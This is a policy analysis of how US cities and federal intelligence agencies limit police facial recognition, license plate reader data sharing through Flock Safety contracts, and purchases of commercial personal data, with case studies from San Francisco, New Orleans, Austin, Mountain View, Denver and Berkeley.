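A city can also forbid a technology instead of reviewing each proposal to buy it. Southerland saw little evidence that approval laws stop police surveillance, but made an exception for such bans. San Francisco adopted the first city ban on facial recognition in May 2019. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police use, according to a trade group's count reported by MacMillan (2024) in the Washington Post. Some laws are narrower and forbid only live identification, in which software checks the faces of people walking past a camera against a watch list. Four states (Maryland, Montana, Vermont and Virginia) and at least 19 cities in other states had barred their police from doing this by 2025, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

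A ban spares the council the impact reports and hearings, but its authors have to foresee every way the police might get a result.

### Gaps in the wording

Police who are banned from buying face-search software can still get matches in other ways. A detective can log in to a system that someone else owns, ask another agency to run a photo, or accept a match that another agency sends without being asked.

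San Francisco's Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or information obtained from it. The list of forbidden acts does not include "request", which appears only in an exception for accidental receipt. That exception protects a department that did not request the information and logs it in its annual report. An officer who asks a neighboring department for a search therefore breaks the rule if he gets a name back. If the search finds nobody, he can argue that he obtained and used nothing.

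Berkeley's ban closed this gap. Harrison and Davila (2019), in *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99*, proposed including "request" in the list of prohibited actions, so asking for a facial recognition result is a violation whatever comes back. Their text also tells staff to destroy unsolicited results without using them. But another clause permits evidence about a specific crime if nobody at the city intentionally solicited it, which would usually cover unsolicited matches from other police forces.

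San Francisco's ban has a second weakness, which dates from an amendment in December 2019. The city had to amend the law within months because it had overlooked the facial recognition built into its own devices (Biometric Update, *San Francisco officials revise ban, forget government devices have in-built facial recognition*). The code now covers the technology "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, this wording may not cover a search that another police force runs on its own software, although San Francisco's police have not relied on that reading.

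The first draft of Boston's ban let police use evidence from a face surveillance system whenever it related to a specific crime, so a detective could have asked the state police for a search and used the results. Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) describes a condition added to close this gap, which required that the evidence was not generated "by or at the request of" the city or its officials. New Orleans went further in December 2020 and also excluded evidence generated with a city official's knowledge, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*.

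| City | Asking another agency for a search | Using a match the police did not ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | Not on the list of forbidden acts, but using the result is a violation | Allowed if the department logs it |
| Berkeley | Forbidden | Allowed as evidence of a specific crime; otherwise staff must destroy it |
| Boston | Not on the list, but the police cannot use the evidence | Allowed as evidence of a specific crime |
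| New Orleans, 2020 to 2022 | Not on the list, but the police could not use the evidence | Allowed only if no city official knew of the search |
| Somerville, Massachusetts | Not on the list, but the police cannot use the result | Forbidden |

Of these bans, Somerville's has the strictest rule on facial recognition results and the strongest penalties. *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (Somerville City Council, 2019) lets a person whose face the city searched sue for at least $1,000 and bars courts from admitting the evidence. A city council probably cannot decide what a state court admits. Boston's ban excludes the evidence only from proceedings before city bodies. Boston also lets any person sue to enforce its ban and recover lawyers' fees, and an employee who breaks it can lose their job.

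### What officials thought the bans allowed

In 2021 the news site The Markup examined 17 bans by reading the official documents and talking to local officials. Its article *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* lists six cities where officials said the police could still receive information from facial recognition: Pittsburgh, Boston, Alameda in California, Madison in Wisconsin, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts.

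The bans differed in their exceptions. Pittsburgh's ordinance does not apply to databases and technology that another government entity runs. An Alameda official testified that the city could use the FBI's software during a crime spree, since the city would not be paying for it. Madison's police said they could use matches from businesses. Easthampton's police accepted matches from other police agencies but not from businesses, and Northampton's police chief thought matches from both were allowed.

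Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed with the Northampton chief, because the city's law forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and contains no exceptions. If Marlow is right, better drafting would not have helped Northampton. Police often cannot tell how the sender of a tip found the name, and Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts worried that they would ignore a ban covering every tip that came from facial recognition.

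The Markup's count reflects what officials believed they could do and gives little indication of how often the police did it. Officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, went to outside agencies even though neither city was among the six.

### Searches by neighboring departments

San Francisco police asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches after the ban took effect, and none produced a match, according to a department summary that MacMillan obtained. Four requests went to a fusion center, an office where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence, and one went to police in neighboring Daly City. Two officers made the fusion center requests, in robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted violations.

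In one case, the searches did not help police identify the suspect. In June 2021 an officer investigating a stabbing sent footage to the fusion center and then to Daly City, and neither found a match. The department had also sent out three bulletins asking other officers to identify the man. On July 3 a San Francisco officer recognized him, and police arrested him, according to the San Francisco Police Department (2023).

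The summary became public because the city's surveillance ordinance requires an annual report. A police spokesman told MacMillan that the requests had broken the ordinance, that the department had not authorized them, and that the city had imposed no penalty. He would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone. The Department of Police Accountability, a city agency, investigated at least the requests related to the stabbing. Secure Justice's 2024 lawsuit, which includes the face searches, was still going on in 2026, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

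A bulletin can also lead to a search that police didn't request. In 2020 San Francisco's police circulated a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun, and analysts at the regional fusion center ran it through their software and sent back a name. The center's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that his staff run a search whenever they receive an identification request. The police said that officers had already recognized the man. Chesa Boudin, then the district attorney, later told MacMillan that he had seen evidence that officers commonly used bulletins in this way, which the police spokesman called an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Whether or not Boudin is right, any ban that excuses unsolicited results is open to this practice, because officers who know that recipients will run a search don't need to ask for one.

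In 2020, Austin's city council passed a resolution banning the use of facial recognition and of "information obtained" from it, with exceptions for imminent danger that the city manager had to approve. Austin police still received the results of at least 13 searches between May 2022 and January 2024 from police in Leander, a suburb that subscribed to Clearview AI. Austin officers had asked for at least six of the searches by email, and it was unclear whether they had asked for at least seven others. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared his name with each other.

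Some of these searches led to charges. One Austin officer replied to a set of photos with "That's him! Thank you very much", and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to a 20-year-old as a suspect in the armed robbery of a convenience store. He said he was innocent, while prosecutors cited a matching hand tattoo and clothing. Austin's police department said it had never authorized the searches and began a review. Clearview's use restriction also failed. The company forbids customers to share access outside their agency, but the Leander officer could still paste pictures into an email.

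### New Orleans, from ban to live alerts

In November 2020 The Lens, a local news site, reported that New Orleans police had been getting face searches from the FBI and the state police, although the city had for years denied using the technology. The police superintendent said he had not known. The council passed its ban the next month, 6 to 1.

The ban lasted about 19 months. Violent crime rose, the police force shrank, and a coalition of businesses and civic groups campaigned against the ban. Jason Williams, who had helped write it as a council member, became district attorney and told the council that facial recognition "could be an amazing tool". In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to lift the ban, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023).

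In August the council added limits. The draft required a judge to approve each request, but the council removed that requirement after criminal court judges objected that they did not yet understand the technology, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The ordinance still required police to report requests to the council and to send a still image to the state's fusion center, where examiners returned a match only if at least two of them agreed. Police could use the system for violent crimes and missing persons but not as a general "surveillance tool".

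Meanwhile, a private network was giving officers facial recognition matches much faster. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded in 2009 by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, collects video from about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private property. Around 200 of them can recognize faces. When one of these cameras matched a passer-by to Lagarde's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. Project NOLA claimed that these cameras had played a role in at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The police included none of these cases in their reports to the council, and most of the arrest reports that The Washington Post obtained did not mention facial recognition.

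New Orleans had no contract with Project NOLA and paid it nothing, so a rule triggered by purchases would not have applied. San Francisco's ordinance is better suited to this situation. A department there needs approval even for an oral agreement under which an outsider regularly supplies surveillance data, and the policy for private cameras bars police from using facial recognition data, according to the San Francisco Police Department (2022).

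District Attorney Williams defended the New Orleans arrangement as no different from a resident calling in a tip about a crime outside her window. In one case, however, a detective looking for a phone thief sent Lagarde still pictures from the city's cameras. Lagarde used software that searches by clothing to find better images, then used facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective confirmed the name from social media and obtained a warrant. Lagarde put the man on his watch list, and a few days later a camera spotted him and police arrested him. A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for video. Even so, Lagarde did more than most residents who call in a tip, because he ran a search on police photographs and then watched for the suspect.

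Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after one of her captains raised the problem and while the Post was requesting records. Two council members proposed an ordinance to let police use live facial recognition, but one of them withdrew it that August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), so the 2022 rules still applied. In September, Project NOLA cut off officers' remote access to its cameras after the police gave homicide footage to a television production company. It restored access after a meeting with Kirkpatrick in November. The face alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

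The cooperation continued after the pause in automatic alerts. Lagarde told NPR (*Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*, 2025) that he still sent city police "unsolicited" tips when a camera spotted someone they wanted, and still ran searches for state and federal agencies. Stanley's *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (2026) cites emails from November 2025 that show officers sending Lagarde photos so that he could locate suspects. Stanley, an ACLU analyst, infers that this continues but acknowledges that he has no proof for the months since. The department dismissed a privacy researcher's complaints against the officers on the ground that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition. Berkeley's list includes "request," which would have made that defense much harder.

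The network was still running in August 2026, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The city has neither authorized nor clearly forbidden the arrangement.

### The case for facial recognition and the case against

New Orleans also provides some of the best evidence that live facial recognition can work. After ten men escaped from the city's jail in May 2025, the state police sent the men's details to Project NOLA. Its cameras found two of them in the French Quarter in less than ten minutes, which led to one arrest, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025). But in Tampa, Florida, where police tried live facial recognition on the street in 2001, police logs showed that the system had not identified anyone in the police database.

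The city's official channel did much worse. From October 2022 to July 2023 the police made 15 requests. Examiners ran 13 searches and found possible matches in five, two of which turned out to be wrong. In another case police arrested a different man. None of the searches led to the arrest of the person matched, and by 2025 there had been one such arrest since October 2022. Opponents cited this record as proof that the technology does not solve crimes, but it is weaker evidence than that because investigators complained that the process was slow, and some of the photos were poor. The first search under the new rules failed because of a low-quality image, according to a summary by NCJA, a criminal justice association.

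Project NOLA's 34 arrests are not a reliable measure of success either. The figure comes from the group's own Facebook posts, nobody has published a full list of cases, and the police sergeant said Lagarde sometimes overstates his technology's role. Without a count of false alerts, nobody can say how often officers stopped the wrong person.

The strongest evidence against the technology is the record of wrongful arrests. MacMillan counted at least seven innocent people police had arrested after a false match, six of them Black, and by May 2025 the Post had counted at least eight. In one case, the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, near New Orleans, obtained a warrant for a man in Georgia over a robbery of luxury purses in Louisiana. The wrongly identified man spent a week in jail. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since police rarely mention the software in their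 reports and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it.

Eight known cases are few compared with all the searches police run, and witnesses also make mistakes. Shaun Ferguson, the police superintendent when New Orleans passed its ban, told the council that members of the public had misidentified people from photographs. But because a face search returns the people who most resemble the suspect, a false match is likely to convince the officer who checks it or a witness later shown the picture. A 2019 federal study also found the tools less accurate for people of color. In New Orleans, all 15 requests concerned Black people.

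Better software would reduce these errors but not eliminate them. If a live network checked 100,000 passers-by in a day and wrongly matched one in 10,000, it would raise ten false alarms. London's police, who park vans with cameras in busy places, say that live facial recognition has led to no false arrests there since 2016. If that is right, careful checking by officers can catch the errors before they lead to an arrest. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, replies that people the system falsely matches still have to prove who they are.

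The other main objection is that the technology lets the police follow anyone, which better accuracy does not resolve. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the EFF's view that facial recognition is too dangerous for police whether or not it is accurate. Project NOLA's operators can enter a name or picture and pull up every recording of that person from the past 30 days, and more accurate software makes that record more complete. The argument for a ban is therefore strongest against live and retrospective tracking, and weaker against a single search for an unknown suspect in a violent crime, provided officers then find independent evidence.

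### Did the bans reduce searches?

New Orleans, which allowed searches from 2022 and counted them, offers a rough comparison. Its police ran 13 official searches in nine months. Austin's police, under a ban, received 13 in about 20 months, in a city more than twice as large. The rate per resident was therefore about six times higher in New Orleans, even though its rules limited searches to violent crimes and missing persons. San Francisco, which is larger than New Orleans, admitted to five or six requests in more than three years.

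These figures suggest that bans cut the number of searches, but both counts are incomplete. The Austin number comes from emails that MacMillan obtained, and officers may have asked for other searches by phone. The New Orleans number leaves out Project NOLA. If police in both cities used informal channels heavily, the difference in official searches is a poor guide to how many faces they searched.

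The bans probably did more to prevent the police from building their own systems. An Austin detective needed a cooperative officer in Leander for every photo, and no city department could buy a subscription that let hundreds of officers search at will. A ban also puts prosecutions at risk. Boudin said he was wary of prosecuting cases that might have relied on information the police had obtained illegally. Boston, however, gave up a tool its police did not want at the time. Its police commissioner told the council that his department did not use facial recognition because it was unreliable. The value of such a ban depends on whether it survives once the software improves.

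It is uncertain whether these bans will last. New Orleans repealed its ban within two years, and San Francisco has allowed exceptions to its own. San Francisco's ban is in the same chapter of the city code as its approval rules, and Proposition E exempted public safety cameras and drones from that chapter, to the extent that the laws on those devices say so. Police use of those devices therefore appears to be exempt from both the ban and the approval rules. The ban still covers other devices, so *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), an opinion piece in 48 Hills, overstates the change when it describes the ban as undercut "into ineffectuality".

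### Why a city ban does not reach federal agents

Boston's ban applies to "any department, agency, bureau, and/or subordinate division" of the city and anyone acting on its behalf. Like other city bans, it does not mention federal officers, and the Constitution's Supremacy Clause keeps cities from regulating how those officers do federal work. San Francisco's code expressly leaves out federally regulated facilities at its airport and port. Portland, Oregon's ban is one of the broadest in the country and covers private businesses open to the public, but it lets Customs and Border Protection scan faces at the airport.

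Immigration agents now use a facial recognition app on the street, and a city with a ban cannot stop them from scanning residents' faces. Anderson (2026) reported for NPR in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* that some local police already have access to the same tool. A Department of Homeland Security document sets out plans to issue it to local police.

Whether each ban covers the app depends on its wording. A Boston officer who opened the app while working for the city would "access" and "use" a face surveillance system, which the ordinance forbids no matter who supplied it. In San Francisco, if the department supplied both the app and the phone, an officer could argue that neither was "City-issued". The city's approval rule covers borrowed technology, but Proposition E lets the police start using a tool before they seek approval. In either city, an officer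 deputized by a federal agency could also argue that he was acting for the federal government at the time. Because the city pays nothing for the app, the council would not learn of it through the budget process.

Cities keep some control over what they contribute. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR that the idea of a city-run live system had stalled in New Orleans because of fears that other agencies would take control of it. She argued that no city ordinance could protect people if the state or federal government demanded access. Project NOLA already sends matches to federal agencies, so residents are still subject to such a system even though the city refused to build its own.

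Federal grants also put pressure on cities making this choice. In 2026 the Justice Department offered $300 million under its Model Cities Initiative, which pays for high-tech policing in places with more than 100,000 people if local officials cooperate with immigration enforcement and meet other conditions. New Orleans, which was short of money, considered applying. Mayor Helena Moreno had opposed lifting the city's facial recognition ban when she was on the council. On August 31 the city announced that it would not apply (Ludwig 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No.”*).

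## Data-sharing terms in license plate reader contracts

A city that buys a surveillance tool can use the contract to limit who sees the data. Limiting access is especially hard with license plate readers because the largest vendor, Flock Safety, links its customers, so police in one state can search records from cameras in another. Flock runs an estimated 80% to 85% of the 120,000 to 140,000 plate readers in the United States, according to *Is the Surveillance Reckoning Finally Here?*, a commentary from the government watchdog group POGO. Flock told TechSpot (2026) that more than 5,000 communities use its products.

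### How one city's records reach other police forces

Flock's software records each car's plate number, make, model and color, along with features such as bumper stickers and roof racks, so an officer can search for a car without knowing its plate. The system alerts police when a plate is on a "hot list", such as a list of stolen cars. Flock's servers also store the records of all other cars, usually for 30 days.

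Sharing settings control which other agencies can search a police department's license plate records. The department can approve agencies one at a time. It can also turn on statewide lookup, which opens its records to every agency in the state that has opted in, or national lookup, which opens them to agencies across the country. A single search can then cover many cities' cameras, and each city's audit log lists the search with the agency's name and the reason the officer gave. The log does not necessarily show whether the car ever passed that city's cameras. The very large totals that cities have reported therefore count every search that included their data, and most of those searches were probably for cars their cameras never recorded.

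### Monroe's contract

Monroe, Washington, signed a two-year contract with Flock Safety in March 2025 for 22 cameras at $66,000 a year. The city owns its data, and Flock promises not to sell it. But Flock also gets a perpetual license to remove identifying details from the data and to use and distribute the resulting data, including to train machine learning software.

Flock deletes footage after 30 days. The city can download copies before then, and the 30-day limit does not apply to those copies.

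The sharing terms are much weaker. Without the city's consent, Flock can disclose footage to police, other officials or "third parties" if the law requires it, or if Flock has a "good faith belief" that disclosure is reasonably necessary for reasons such as complying with legal process or dealing with an emergency. Other agencies are supposed to have access only if Monroe authorizes them, but the main agreement does not specify the sharing settings, who can change them, or whether Flock must tell the city about a change. It also has no clause on audit logs.

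The city of Monroe may use Flock Safety's system only for crime prevention, prosecution and "bona fide investigations and evidence gathering for law enforcement purposes". An immigration agent could argue that his work qualifies. Flock's earlier standard terms were broader and allowed any "legitimate public safety and/or business purpose" within the law, which is close to an any-lawful-use clause. Monroe also promises to obey all laws on sharing data, so responsibility for a badly chosen setting falls largely on the city. Flock can upgrade the platform as it sees fit, as long as the upgrade does not materially change the contract, and it could add AI search the same way.

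The contract makes it difficult for Monroe to leave. It renews for another two years unless one side gives 30 days' notice. Before then, Monroe can leave if Flock commits a material breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days, if Flock goes out of business, or if the city has no money appropriated for the cameras. Flock can end the contract if the customer becomes involved in a "scandal" that would hurt Flock's reputation, but Monroe has no matching right if Flock is involved in one. Flock's liability is generally capped at one year's fees, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

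### Mountain View's open settings

California has barred police from sharing license plate data with out-of-state and federal agencies since 2016, according to Briefly's *Out-of-state police access Silicon Valley license plate readers*. Mountain View's policy went further and required its police to approve each California agency before that agency could search the city's data.

In January 2026 the police disclosed that both rules had failed. National lookup had been on for the city's first camera from August to November 2024. Agencies that searched its data included two offices of the federal firearms bureau, two Air Force bases and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area, according to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026). Statewide lookup had been on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras until January 5, 2026. The Mountain View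 Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) found that more than 250 agencies without approval ran about 600,000 searches that included the city's data in the year to December 2025.

The police had already been auditing the system, but they mostly checked their own officers' searches, and their occasional checks on outside agencies found no violations. They discovered the problem only when they audited the whole network. The city describes that audit as its own initiative, but police chief Mike Canfield told the Voice that the newspaper's request for the search records had partly prompted it.

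Nobody could establish who had turned on the lookups. The city blames Flock, and Canfield said the company had never told his department that the settings existed. According to the police report to the council, described in the Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police recommend terminating license plate camera contract* (2026), an administrator could switch either lookup on or off with a "single click". The report also said that Flock kept no log of such changes when it installed the cameras. A city with Monroe's contract would have struggled to prove a breach, and without that proof it could not have ended the contract early on that ground.

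Approved agencies were also a risk. El Cajon police ran about 7,000 searches with Mountain View's permission while California's attorney general was suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. Mountain View removed El Cajon only after the Voice asked about it. Lisa Femia of the EFF calls the wider problem "side door sharing", in which an officer with access runs a search for someone without it. New settings cannot stop this, because the officer's access is legitimate.

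Canfield shut off the cameras on February 2, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract on February 24. The city had paid Flock $154,650. Canfield still considered the cameras essential and credited them with helping to investigate burglaries and a kidnapping.

### Immigration searches and other breaches

Denver's audit logs contained more than two dozen searches by police in the city of Loveland on behalf of ICE, according to the ACLU of Colorado (2025). Officers in Windsor gave "ICE" as the reason for their searches, and police in Texas, Florida and several other states also ran immigration searches. Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, said there was no evidence that anyone had used the city's data for civil immigration enforcement. His statement could be consistent with the logs, since an officer may write "ICE" when helping with a criminal case, and a search may find nothing. In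 Oakland, logs from July 2025 indicated that California police had shared the city's plate data with ICE, according to a coalition letter published by the ACLU of Northern California (2025).

Other searches broke the rules regardless of their purpose. In Los Altos, next to Mountain View, police from Massachusetts, Georgia and other states had run hundreds of searches, and officials there also said Flock had turned on the lookups without asking. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) reports that a resident of the Texas city discovered that 459 outside agencies had run 1.6 million searches, and that the city canceled its $87,500 contract.

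Flock says that its customers control their data. It has also said that it does not work with immigration authorities, although a Denver television station, 9NEWS, reported a secret partnership with the Border Patrol, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026) supports Flock's claim about customer control. City staff wrote that they had contacted agencies with publicized problems, and that every problem came from permissive default settings rather than from Flock overriding a customer's choice. They added that Flock had since made its defaults restrictive and ended its federal data-sharing pilots.

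Redwood City's audit is hard to reconcile with that account. Police there traced 96 improper searches to Flock wrongly classifying agencies as Californian and 64 to what Flock called a caching error. Flock ran three more without permission to demonstrate its product, according to The Almanac. Even where a default setting was the cause, Flock had chosen that setting. The cities are also partly to blame, because they bought a networked product without checking who was on the network.

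### What Denver and Berkeley negotiated

Denver tried to fix its contract before giving up on Flock. Mayor Mike Johnston had extended it in July 2025 for $498,500, just under the $500,000 threshold for a council vote. In October he announced new terms, CBS News reported. Flock would pay $100,000 for any improper release of Denver's data, accept searches only for certain crimes, and block searches related to immigration or reproductive health care. Outside agencies would have to sign a promise not to share data with the federal government, and the state attorney general could prosecute those that broke it, according to Denver7. Before then, more than 80 agencies and four FBI agents had access to Denver's data.

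Denver's terms with Flock lasted about four months. In February 2026 the city auditor refused to countersign the contract because of the "risk of liability", and days later Denver announced a switch to Flock's competitor Axon. The police chief had argued that the readers were indispensable for catching people suspected of the worst crimes. Under the new contract, Denver keeps the cameras and again limits access to agencies that accept its standards.

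Berkeley negotiated harder than any other city described here. According to Humbert, O'Keefe and colleagues (2026) in *Public Safety Technology*, Flock accepted every change the city attorney proposed, and four council members then asked for more. The council members expected Flock to accept these too.

| Subject | Monroe, signed 2025 | Berkeley, terms sought in March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymized data | Flock can use it forever | Flock can use it only during the contract |
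| Disclosure to a government agency | On Flock's "good faith belief" | Only on a legal request and with the city's written consent, unless the law forbids telling the city |
| Changes to data sharing | No clause | City must consent in writing first |
| Unauthorized sharing | Damages, generally capped at a year's fees | $150,000 per violation |
| Leaving early | Uncured breach, no funds, or Flock's insolvency | Any reason, on 30 days' notice |

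In May 2026 the council declined, by a vote of 5 to 4, to sign the full agreement, which would have added drones and investigative software. It extended only the plate reader contract, for 12 months at up to $200,000, and told staff to negotiate for the stronger terms (Berkeley City Council, 2026).

The $150,000 penalty depends on what counts as a "violation," which the contract would need to define. If each search counts, a mistake like Mountain View's would cost Flock billions of dollars, which no court is likely to award. If each wrong setting counts, the penalty is small compared with the $30 million to $60 million in liability that a leaked city attorney's memo warned Berkeley about, according to Stop Flock's *Berkeley Extends Surveillance Contract With Flock Safety but Rejects Major Expansion*. The right to leave is simpler, and Boulder, Colorado, also obtained one, with 30 days' notice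 and no financial penalty, while it invited competing bids, according to the City of Boulder.

### Cancellation as a sanction

Most cities that left Flock did so without waiting for better terms. Michigan Public (2026) reported that at least 30 localities turned off their Flock cameras or canceled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026. By October 22, the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm suing over plate readers in two cities, had counted 284 local governments that had canceled or not renewed plate reader contracts, mostly with Flock. Its count excludes places that only paused or changed vendors, such as Denver.

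Of the 30 departures listed for October, 21 were early terminations. Officials mostly cited residents' objections, cost or abuses elsewhere, and none of the listed reasons was a breach found in the place's own logs. Governments have therefore cancelled more out of political disapproval of the vendor than to penalize it for breaking a particular contract.

Some cities have decided to leave license plate reader networks for reasons related to the other members. Hutto, Texas, left because partner agencies searching its data did not have to follow its police department's policies. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the tool was "less useful" after other local governments had dropped it, so each departure may make the next one easier. After a city cancels, its neighbors' cameras can still record residents who drive there. The city of Newburgh, New York, ended its contract,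 but the neighboring town of Newburgh kept its cameras.

Other cities renewed after hearing the same complaints. Oakland's council voted 7 to 1 in December 2025 to continue its contract, with support from Chinatown business owners and the local NAACP branch, according to Flock Safety's *Oakland City Council Votes 7–1 to Continue Contract with Flock* (2025). Richmond, California, voted 4 to 3 to extend its contract in March 2026 (Khalid, 2026). Flock says new city partnerships in 2026 have outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one, though it has not published the figures. The 284 departures equal less than 6% of the number of communities it says it serves.

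Flock has nevertheless changed its terms. In August, its chief legal officer announced in *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026) that unauthorized sharing of customer data would be a prima facie breach, so a city has to show only that the sharing happened. Flock also gave up its right to disclose data to an agency that cites a risk of imminent harm, and made it easier for customers to leave when a council withdraws funding. Haley credited customers' negotiations and critics' demands for the changes, and the timing suggests that cancellations also contributed. Customers with standalone contracts like Monroe's do not get the new terms automatically.

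### Which terms needed someone to read the logs

A few controls work without anyone monitoring them. Automatic deletion limits how far back an outside search can reach, although no audit described here tested whether Flock deletes on schedule. In March 2025 Flock disabled national lookup for all California agencies, according to Briefly's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras*, so protection no longer depended on each city noticing the setting. This block still depends on Flock classifying each agency correctly, which it failed to do in Redwood City. A right to end the contract for any reason is also useful without an audit, because the city does not have to prove anything.

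Denver's search filter can automatically reject a search when the officer gives immigration as the reason, but an officer can enter a different reason, and someone would have to compare the search logs with case files to detect this. Data ownership clauses did not stop the searches in Mountain View, because an agency can search data without owning it.

A city can enforce penalties, purpose limits, breach clauses and outside agencies' promises only if someone finds the violations. Mountain View's police concluded that a city should appoint a dedicated auditor and test its permissions and logs before the cameras go live. These steps would be the cheapest improvement for most cities, which can take them without the vendor's agreement if the software keeps the logs. The contract should therefore require Flock to record every change to the settings and give the city those records.

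Outsiders have done much of the reviewing of search logs so far, and they can do it only if the police release complete logs. Mountain View's police removed the reason for each search from the records they gave the Voice because they said it might identify people. Canfield said nothing had "jumped off the page" in an initial review, but the newspaper could not check whether any of the 600,000 searches were for immigration enforcement.

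## Agencies' own rules for buying personal data

Federal agencies wrote most of the limits on their own purchases of personal data. Congress has passed no law that governs what they buy from data brokers, and they do not need a city council's approval. The most detailed rules apply to the intelligence community, 18 organizations including the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the intelligence branches of the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the military services. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the group, wrote those rules.

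### What the agencies did not know in 2022

ODNI asked a panel of outside advisers to spend 90 days studying how the agencies buy and use CAI. The panel finished its report in January 2022 (ODNI, 2022). ODNI declassified it in June 2023, after Senator Ron Wyden pressed for its release and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, filed a public records request.

The advisers found that the agencies did not know what data they held. They wrote that the intelligence community could not improve how it handles commercially available information (CAI) "unless and until it knows what it is doing with CAI". Baumohl (2023) explains in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, written for EPIC, that ODNI had asked the agencies for this information in early 2021 and got incomplete answers, and that the advisers had to work from a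 sample.

Earlier counts had failed partly because they relied on purchasing records. An agency's contract files cover only the contracts it signed, but it can also receive data bought by another agency. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), for instance, funded another agency that bought smartphone location data. The advisers therefore recommended looking for the data in contracts, in audits of what flows through an agency's computers, and when analysts plan to use a dataset.

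The advisers also thought the existing rules were out of date. The rules treated anything the public could buy as publicly available information, in the same broad category as a newspaper. By 2022 that category included information about nearly everyone, of a kind the government could once have obtained, if at all, only by investigating a particular person. Some agencies had classed data without names as harmless because they did not intend to identify anyone in it, a reading the advisers called "unacceptably narrow". The DIA's location data did not distinguish American phones from foreign ones when it arrived. The agency separated them afterwards and could still search the American part.

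The agencies had no common position on whether *Carpenter* applied to them. The DIA had told Congress in January 2021 that it did not need a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence purposes.

The advisers studied only data that the general public can buy, so their report leaves out products that companies sell only to governments. They acknowledged this large gap. Baumohl gives the example of the CIA, which reportedly paid AT&T more than $10 million a year to search its phone records for overseas terrorism suspects.

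### The test for sensitive data

ODNI responded in May 2024 with its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), which the agencies had to adopt by August. Later that year ODNI replaced it with a formal policy memorandum of the same title, ICPM 504 (01), which keeps nearly all of the wording. ODNI made a technical amendment on February 6, 2025, according to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, a web summary.

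Suppose an intelligence agency wants to license a feed of phone locations from a broker, mainly to follow people in foreign ports. The agency first has to decide whether the feed is "Sensitive CAI", because most of the policy's requirements apply only to data in that class. The feed is sensitive if it meets two conditions:

1. The agency pays a company for it, or gets free something the company would normally charge for, such as a trial subscription.
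2. The agency knows or reasonably expects that the feed contains at least one of the following:
   - a "substantial volume" of personally identifiable information about US persons, who are mostly citizens and permanent residents;
   - more than a "de minimis" (trivial) volume of data on such matters as health, finances, religion or political opinions that someone could trace to specific US persons;
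   - more than a de minimis volume of data on the sensitive activities of US persons or anyone in the United States, including activities that over time establish a pattern of life, reveal affiliations, or show people exercising rights such as free speech and assembly.

The second condition corrects the loose reading the advisers had criticized. Data counts if someone could trace it to a person by combining it with other available information, even if the agency doesn't intend to do so. The memorandum gives a phone's location over an extended period as an example of personally identifiable information. A feed of phone locations covering the whole United States would clearly be sensitive.

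The feed of foreign ports is harder to classify because neither "substantial" nor "de minimis" has a numerical threshold. If Americans own 3,000 of its million phones, their 0.3% share could seem trivial, even though the feed reveals the movements of 3,000 people. The agency that wants the data makes this judgment. The main check on it is an annual report to ODNI, in which an agency must explain why it classed data as not sensitive if it knows that another agency classed the same or similar data as sensitive, so the check cannot work for a dataset only one agency buys.

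Another hard case is internet netflow, which records that two computers exchanged traffic but not what they sent. The NSA confirmed in a December 2023 letter to Wyden that it buys such records, including for communications entirely within the United States. A single record reveals little, but a month of them could show that someone regularly visits the website of a clinic or a political group, if the analyst can link the internet address to a person. Under the policy's wording, the possibility of that link should make the records sensitive.

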